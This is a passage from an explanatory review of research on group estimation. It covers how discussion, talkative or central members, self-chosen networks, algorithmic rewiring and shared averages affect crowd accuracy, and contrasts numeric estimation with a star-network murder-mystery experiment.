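In the 2017 experiment by Becker and his colleagues, groups with equal ties usually became more accurate when they exchanged numbers. In the new experiment, such groups improved in 45 of 100 trials, which is not significantly different from half (*p* = 0.37). In the earlier studies that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, numeric exchange had improved the mean in 61% of trials. If the trials were independent, 45 successes in 100 would be compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 55%. That range is below 61%, so the new experiment did not repeat the earlier gain.

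Becker and colleagues don't settle on an explanation for what went wrong, but they suggest some possibilities. People may have paid less attention to one another's numbers, or something about the questions may have broken the link between accuracy and stubbornness. Their data fit the second explanation to some extent, since groups still tended to improve when their more accurate members were more stubborn and to get worse when their less accurate members were.

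The kind of question may also matter. All ten questions in the new experiment asked for counts or amounts, such as the price a Picasso sold for at auction or the number of shootings in Chicago. None asked for a percentage, the kind of question on which numeric exchange had worked best in 2017.

### Does the biggest talker decide?

Becker and colleagues measured how central each person was in a discussion by counting the messages they sent. Groups were more likely to improve when the most talkative person's first estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth, both in the new experiment and in the older chats (*p* < 0.01 in each).

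Talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones. The correlation between error and talkativeness was −0.01 in the older data and 0.05 in the new data. Dalkey's complaint about meetings therefore also applies to chat rooms of strangers. If talking more brings more influence, discussion gives extra weight to talkative people, who are about as accurate as a randomly chosen member.

But the first result doesn't prove that the biggest talker moved the group. When most members are on the same side of the mean as the truth, the most talkative person usually is too. The group might then improve because the majority persuaded everyone else, and the talker would appear influential only because they were in the majority. Separating the two explanations would require comparing groups that have the same share of members on the truth's side but whose biggest talkers are on opposite sides of the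 mean.

Becker and colleagues tested centralisation more directly by measuring how unequally people contributed. They used a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone sends the same number of messages and close to 1 when one person sends them all. If central people are responsible, the truth-side share should matter more in groups where a few people do most of the talking. The results leaned in this direction but were far from conclusive (*p* = 0.31 in the older data and 0.32 in the new).

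The test the researchers originally planned gave a significant result in the older data, but it left out members who had sent no messages, which makes a group look more equal than it is. When they included the silent members, the effect was no longer significant. They had expected the test to be inconclusive because a reliable answer would have required an impractically large experiment.

The number of messages someone sends is also a crude measure of their influence, since one good argument may sway a group more than ten remarks. The analysis did not measure persuasiveness or status, and strangers in an anonymous chat room have little or no status. Becker and colleagues think that real organisations, where people know who is senior, may be more centralised than the groups they studied. This is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it.

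### A few debates against a large crowd

A large experiment in Buenos Aires suggests that discussion can do more than give extra influence to a random member, which alone would not make the group more accurate on average. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people in the audience of a public event eight questions, including one about the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first had 20 seconds to answer each question alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

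The researchers had complete records for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates. Very little of this improvement came from people thinking again, because the error of the average fell by less than 3% on the questions they did not discuss.

A single group's answer was no more accurate than the mean of its five members' first estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the mean of their ten members' first estimates. Averaging the groups' answers was more accurate only with three or more groups. Navajas and colleagues found that this was because discussion made the groups' answers less biased than their initial means but also pushed the answers further apart from one another.

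Suppose that the initial means of small groups are 30 too low on average and typically vary by 10 around that level. After discussion, the groups are only 15 too low but vary by 28. (The numbers are invented.) The typical error is then:

| | One group | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 31.6 | 30.4 |
| After discussion | 31.8 | 20.5 |

Averaging four groups' estimates halves the random variation but doesn't reduce the shared bias. Averaging therefore helps much more after a discussion that has replaced some of that bias with random variation.

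Different people dominating different groups could explain the extra variation. It would not explain the smaller bias, because giving random members extra influence would leave any shared bias in place.

To test whether groups ignored outliers or followed their better members, Navajas and colleagues tried seven such rules, including the median, the mean without extreme estimates, an average weighted by confidence, and the estimate of the most confident member. The real groups were more accurate than all seven.

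The researchers then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 20 groups of five students and asked them how they had reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students gave an average of 7.7 to sharing arguments and reasoning together, about 6.4 to following whoever sounded most confident, and about 4.2 to averaging the estimates. These ratings are weak evidence that reasoning made the difference, because people may like to believe that they reasoned. The rating for following the most confident speaker also suggests that some groups did have central people.

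### Breaking the problem into parts

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) moved the experiment into chat rooms and kept the conversations, which are better evidence than people's memories of what they said. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, they distinguish two ways for a group to agree on the height of the Eiffel Tower. Four people who have guessed 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres could drop the extremes and average the other two, which gives 350. Or they could set aside their guesses and reason that the tower is about as high as a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high. This method, called *Fermi estimation* after the physicist Enrico Fermi, also gives 350 here, which is 26 metres too high.

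In their first study, 125 groups of four had up to five minutes to discuss each question. The groups' answers were much more accurate than the means of their members' initial estimates, with an average error of 0.72 compared with 1.18 on a standardised scale. Ten trained raters scored how much each conversation relied on breaking the problem into parts and how much it relied on combining numbers. Groups that broke the problem up more had smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variance in error.

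The second study tested whether the method makes groups more accurate. The researchers told 30 groups to break the problem into parts and another 30 to share and combine their initial estimates. The groups that broke the problem down had lower errors (*p* = 0.039), but the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the 95% confidence interval for its size includes zero. Stafford, who is enthusiastic about the research in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, notes that 30 groups per condition are too few for a well-powered test.

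In a third study, 80 people who used the method in groups improved more than 80 who used it alone. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that members corrected one another's assumptions, and phrases such as "too much" and "too little" were indeed more common in the group chats. But group members also learn what three other people think, which would improve their estimates even if they only averaged the four opinions. The preregistered test compares individuals' errors. A stricter test of reasoning together would compare each group's answer with the average answer of four people who had used the method alone.

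Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also argue that no one dominated the discussions in their study. When they ranked the members of each group by accuracy or by confidence, each rank sent about a quarter of the messages. This shows that accurate and confident people did not talk more than others, much as Becker and colleagues found for accuracy, but people may still have talked unequally. Each rank would average a quarter of the messages even if one person sent most of them in every group, as long as that person was equally likely to hold any of the four ranks.

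### Can reasoning escape the averaging model?

In principle, discussion can lead a group to calculate an answer outside the range of its members' initial estimates, which a weighted average can never do. If the four people had guessed 500, 600, 700 and 800 metres, no weighted average of their guesses could be below 500, but counting storeys would still lead them to 350. Navajas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which groups reached answers outside their members' initial range. Those experiments used classroom concept questions and number puzzles, where people can often demonstrate that an answer is right, which is harder to do for something like the price of a Picasso.

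When a group's answer lies within the range of its members' original guesses, we can't tell from the answer alone how the group reached it. If the guesses were 100, 200, 500 and 800, the group could arrive at 350 by averaging the middle two or by counting storeys. Any answer within the range equals some weighted average of the guesses, so Navajas and colleagues did not rule out averaging in general when they rejected seven particular rules. Their groups might have given more weight to members who knew something, in a way that none of the seven rules captures.

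The averaging model is useful for describing how opinions combine, but it leaves out that people can produce information by talking that none of them had at the start. A group that reasons together can still have central people. If one member suggests that the tower has 100 storeys and the others accept this without question, that person's guess determines the answer, even if everyone helps with the multiplication.

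## Can a group's connections be arranged to improve its estimates?

The organiser of a numeric exchange decides whose estimates each member sees, whereas nobody plans who will dominate a conversation. Organisers could therefore give well-informed people more influence, if they or the members can tell who those people are.

### Letting members choose whom to follow

Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, let group members choose their own connections. In two online experiments with 1,421 people, groups of 12 looked at scatter plots, which show pairs of measurements as dots, and estimated how strongly the measurements were correlated. Within a round, everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some people got clear plots while others got plots with few dots or misleading outliers. Each person's plots stayed at the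 same level of clarity for ten rounds. The researchers then reassigned these levels among the members, without telling them, for another ten rounds.

In every round, people answered alone, then saw some other members' estimates and revised their own. In the first experiment, some groups had a fixed random network in which everyone had three neighbours. In other groups, members saw how well everyone had done and could choose up to three people to follow in the next round.

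Group error was 18% lower when members chose their connections. It was 40% lower in rounds 6–10 and 16–20, after members had had time to find good sources.

Unequal influence can make a group more accurate. Suppose four of the 12 members are typically off by 5, four by 10 and four by 20, and their errors are independent and don't tend to be too high or too low. The plain mean of all 12 estimates is typically off by 3.8. If the four best members share all the influence equally, the group is typically off by 2.5. Nobody has to plan this, because people who want a good estimate for themselves follow those with high scores, and the more followers someone has, the more their estimate counts. In the experiment, Freeman's centralisation score, calculated from the number of followers, rose over the rounds.

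Copying the top scorer can't be the whole explanation, because a group that only did this could never beat its best member. *The Wisdom of the Network* (Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, compared the self-chosen networks with groups whose members worked alone. In the later rounds of each half, the mean estimate of a self-chosen network had 21% less error than the best person in a group whose members worked alone. Accurate people also held on to their own estimates more firmly, which added to the influence they had from being followed.

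The design suited learning whom to follow, because someone with a clear plot in one round also had one in the next, which made past accuracy a good guide to later accuracy. Past accuracy was not a good guide in the 2017 experiment by Becker and colleagues, so if members had chosen whom to follow, they would mostly have followed people who had been lucky.

### Missing scores and outdated ones

In the second experiment, all the networked groups could choose whom to follow, but they differed in which scores they saw:

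| Comparison | Group error, all rounds | Group error, rounds 6–10 and 16–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Own score instead of no scores | −11% | −29% |
| Everyone's scores instead of only one's own | −16% | −29% |

The −11% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.096). In the later rounds of each half, groups that saw everyone's scores had roughly half the error of groups that saw none.

Even without scores, accurate people attracted somewhat more followers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own confidence, since someone who is sure of an answer can conclude that a neighbour who disagrees is unreliable and stop following them. These groups did not become more accurate with practice. After the reshuffle, their members' individual errors tended to grow, though this too could be chance (*p* = 0.084). The groups still did better than people who worked alone.

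Reshuffling the plots can make a group that has learned whom to trust less accurate. If the four leaders in the example now have the worst plots, the group's typical error rises to 10, compared with 3.8 for the plain mean. In the experiment, the networks became slightly less centralised after the reshuffle, then centralised again around the members who now had good information.

How quickly people should switch whom they consult depends on how often conditions change. In simulations by Almaatouq and colleagues, networks that rewired quickly did better when changes were frequent, but slower ones eventually became more accurate when changes were rare. In the simulations in *Emergence of opinion leaders in reference networks*, where people decided by majority rule, groups did worse in the long run when members were stricter about whom they kept consulting.

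### Algorithms that choose who sees whom

Many questions come up only once, so there are no past scores to go by. Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*, designed three rules that do without them. Each rule changes the connections in a group of 16 between rounds of revision:

- *Mean-extreme* shows an estimate from one end of the range to the three people at the other end. If the group mean is in the lower half of the scale, the three highest estimators see the lowest estimate. If it is in the upper half, the three lowest see the highest.
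- *Polarise* stops the highest and lowest estimators from seeing anyone, and shows each of their estimates to two of the four people in the middle.
- *Scheduling* gives everyone a new partner in each round, whatever their estimates are.

The mean-extreme rule works much like trimming outliers. In the earlier example, nine people estimated 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 800. Their mean of 150 is in the lower half of the range, so the people who said 90, 100 and 800 see the estimate of 40. If each of them moves a third of the way towards it and nobody else moves, the mean falls to about 118. This is closer to the truth if the true value is 90, but further from it if the true value is 200.

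The polarise rule is meant to preserve diversity, but with these nine estimates it would pull the people in the middle far more strongly towards 800 than towards 40. It should therefore work better when the two extremes are about equally far from the middle.

Scheduling spreads information without repeating it. Each person's estimate reflects two people's information after one round, four people's after two, eight people's after three and all 16 people's after four. If partners always move to the midpoint between their estimates, everyone ends up at the initial group mean. The mean stays constant throughout because one partner's estimate rises by as much as the other's falls. Scheduling therefore preserves equal influence, and can improve on the initial mean only if accurate people adjust their estimates less than their partners do.

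Burton and colleagues first simulated groups that judged how likely a statement was to be true. Compared with a fixed network, mean-extreme and scheduling reduced the group's squared error in eight of nine settings, while polarise tended to increase it. When everyone started with a strong bias towards the wrong answer, mean-extreme often did harm and polarise helped slightly more often.

They then recruited 704 people for an online experiment and put them in groups of 16, with 11 groups for each rule and 11 with fixed networks. In January 2021, the groups answered ten forecasting questions, such as whether Bitcoin would be worth less than $30,000 on 8 February. For each one, people gave a probability and a short reason, then revised both four times.

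The preregistered test showed no reliable difference between the four conditions (*p* = 0.50). The researchers also compared how much each group's error changed during the exchange, an analysis they had not preregistered. Polarise did better than the fixed networks (*p* = 0.044), but the differences between conditions were no longer significant with absolute errors instead of squared ones.

The experiment may have been a poor test of the rules, because the participants had little knowledge to share. The groups with fixed networks had an average squared error of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" to every question. The sample was also little more than half the planned 1,280.

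To see whether the kind of question mattered, Burton and colleagues simulated the rules again, this time starting from real people's answers to 54 numerical questions in four earlier experiments:

| Rule | Questions on which it had the lowest error | Average skewness of the estimates on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-extreme | 31 | 9.5 |
| Scheduling | 8 | 3.2 |
| Polarise | 15 | 1.6 |
| Fixed network | 0 | none |

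Skewness measures how lopsided the estimates are, and an organiser can calculate it without knowing the true answer. But mean-extreme, which performed best most often, had a slightly higher average error over all 54 questions than the other three conditions. When it did worse, it must have done so by a larger margin than when it did better. Choosing the central person at random carries the same risk.

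An organiser might do better by choosing a rule to fit the skewness, but the researchers found this pattern in the same 54 questions and did not test it on new ones. An organiser who can apply mean-extreme or polarise also already has everybody's estimates, so could calculate a median instead. The rules would still be worthwhile if they made individual members more accurate, but the experiment showed no reliable effect on individual error either.

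### Changing what people see

Changing how members see one another's estimates may be simpler than rearranging the network. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, by Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), reports an experiment in which 216 people, in groups of 12, answered 42 questions, from the number of marbles in a jar to the number of stars in the Milky Way. Before giving a second answer, some saw a list of one to 11 randomly chosen estimates from the rest of their group, and others saw only the geometric mean of such estimates and how many there were.

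People followed an average of others' estimates more than a list of them. When the average summarised many estimates, people who revised their own moved about 55% of the way towards it, compared with 45% for a sorted list and 38% for an unsorted one. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* suggests that a list makes people more cautious because it shows how much the others disagree. Showing more than three to five estimates made little further difference to how people used them.

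Individual accuracy improved about equally with lists and averages, but the group's median improved only slightly with lists and not at all with averages. Random selection gives every member the same chance of being seen, so it doesn't favour accurate people. The slight gain came from people's tendency to trust numbers higher than their own, which partly offset their tendency to guess too low.

In *Crowd control*, the same researchers deliberately chose which estimates participants saw. Some saw the estimates closest to the group's median, which removed extreme values. Others saw estimates chosen to counteract underestimation, which reduced their bias. This method needs no information about individual members, but the organiser has to know how much people usually underestimate on such questions.

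### When people would rather not share

In these experiments, people's estimates were shared with others automatically. Analysts at rival firms may prefer to keep theirs private, and that changes which network is best.

*Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing* (Wang, Civilini and colleagues, 2026) models people who estimate the mix of colours in a box of balls. Each person draws some balls and either shows them to all their neighbours, paying a cost for each neighbour, or keeps them private. Those who keep their draws private can still use what others share. People earn more for more accurate estimates, and they tend to imitate neighbours who have earned more.

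If everyone shares, it is best for everyone to be connected to everyone. But sharing is also least likely to survive in this network, because each person bears the burden of sharing with so many neighbours. Among all 21 possible networks of five people, a line was best at sustaining sharing, but it spread little information. For the rewards and burdens of sharing in the main example, the ring had the lowest average individual error.

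In a very large network where everyone has the same number of ties, the best number is approximately

√(reward × draws per person ÷ (difficulty × cost) + 1) − 1

Here "difficulty" is the probability that two balls drawn at random, with replacement, have different colours. With two equally common colours, one draw per person and a sharing cost of 1, the best number of ties is 4 if the reward is 12 and 8 if the reward is 40. Higher rewards for accuracy make it worthwhile to share with more people.

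In the model, putting the best-informed people at the centre was also not always best. At some reward levels, groups did best when people with more ties had fewer draws, because a well-connected person with a lot of information loses the most by sharing it.

Wang and colleagues measure the error of individuals' estimates, not of the group's. If everyone has the same number of ties and draws, the mean of their estimates is the same whether all of them share or none do. So the ring gives its members the lowest individual error but does not improve the group estimate. The researchers tested the model in simulations, not on people.

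Changing how people listen might also improve a group's estimates. In *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, Mahjabin and Baten (2025) simulated people who were better than others at judging evidence and less inclined to favour their own political party. Errors fell both in star networks and in networks where everyone had the same number of ties. But the simulation gave better evidence to people with more accurate estimates, so those who judged evidence well were bound to find good sources. The simulations show how much this skill would help, but they don't test whether it can be taught.

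### When equal influence is the safer default

The methods differ greatly in what an organiser or the members have to know:

| Method | What it requires | Result for the group estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Members choose whom to follow | Past accuracy, which must persist | 18% less error than fixed equal ties, 40% less after learning |
| Mean-extreme or polarise | Everyone's current estimates, and their shape to choose between the rules | No reliable difference in the experiment |
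| Scheduled partners | Neither past accuracy nor current estimates | No reliable difference in the experiment |
| Random estimates, listed or averaged | Neither past accuracy nor the shape of the estimates | Slight gain or none |

Only the method that uses past accuracy has produced a large gain with real people. It suits groups that repeatedly answer similar questions and find out the right answers soon afterwards, such as teams that forecast weekly sales.

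Equal influence is safer when there is no up-to-date record of members' accuracy, as with one-off questions or groups whose well-informed members may have changed since anyone last checked. Making someone central without knowing whether they are accurate is like choosing a centre at random, which can't reduce a group's expected error.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues against a single default arrangement, because a central person can improve the group's estimate more often than not when initial estimates are heavy-tailed. But an organiser can rely on this only with some reason to think that the truth is on the same side of the mean as most of the estimates.

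### Finding an answer is different from averaging

This advice applies to estimating numbers. *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems* (Shore, Bernstein and Jang, 2019) describes an experiment that gave 1,620 people a murder mystery instead. The star network, in which one central person is connected to everyone else, did best.

Groups of nine had 15 minutes to name the killer. Members could search for clues, send them to their neighbours and see which suspect each neighbour favoured. The early clues pointed to an innocent suspect. After five minutes, new clues made it possible to identify the real killer, and after ten, a message to everyone ruled out the innocent suspect. To succeed, a group had to abandon an answer that many of its members already agreed on.

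| Network | Average number correct, out of nine | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Connected core, with outer members tied only to the core | 4.4 | 4 |
| Everyone connected to everyone | 3.5 | 1 |
| Three linked cliques | 3.2 | 3 |
| Isolated people | 3.2 | 3 |

The star's average was clearly higher than that of the isolated people or the linked cliques. Its lead over the fully connected groups was less certain (*p* < 0.1), but those groups failed badly much more often than the star. In at least half of them, at most one person had the right answer at the end.

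Shore and colleagues attribute this to how much pressure people felt to agree. In a fully connected group, a person whose eight neighbours all gave the same answer gave it too 85–100% of the time. People on the edge of a star saw only the central person's answer and matched it about 55% of the time, so they were more likely to notice that the evidence had changed. The central person could see all their answers and was typically the third in the group to settle on the right one. Among outer people who had not yet found the right answer, 64% went on to adopt it when the central person had already settled on it, compared with 29% when the central person had not. This is a correlation within groups, so it doesn't prove that the central person persuaded the others.

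The benefit depends on two-way communication, according to the published version of the study, *Network Centralization and Collective Adaptability to a Shifting Environment* (Bernstein, Shore and Jang, 2023). The researchers also tested a network in which the core could influence the outer members but saw little of what they thought, and its groups averaged only 3.1 correct answers. The people at the centre were randomly chosen strangers. A boss in that position might be slower to give up an answer, and the others might be slower to suggest a new one.

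A group solving a mystery can benefit from one member's discovery in a way that a group making an estimate cannot. If each of nine people independently has a 20% chance of finding the decisive clue, there is an 87% chance that at least one will find it. One is enough if the others can recognise a good answer, since they can then drop their own completely. Keeping the outer members apart keeps their chances independent, and the central member can pass on whatever they find.

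When people estimate a number, there is usually no clue that shows one estimate to be right. A group gets closer to the truth by letting many people's errors cancel out, and putting one person at the centre interferes with this by giving that person's error extra weight. So stars can waste information when people average estimates, even though they succeeded in the mystery, which involved no averaging.

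Star networks don't suit every problem with a demonstrable answer either. In *Shared language in the team network-performance association*, Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt (2023) describe the view that centralised networks limit knowledge transfer, which makes it harder for team members to find productive combinations of what they know. In the mystery, by contrast, a single message was enough to rule out the wrong suspect.

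Real tasks often require a group both to find facts and to make estimates. A team forecasting a product's sales may first need to discover that a competitor is about to cut its prices, which one member can prove by showing the others the announcement. The team must then estimate how many customers it will lose, and no member can prove the others' estimates wrong.
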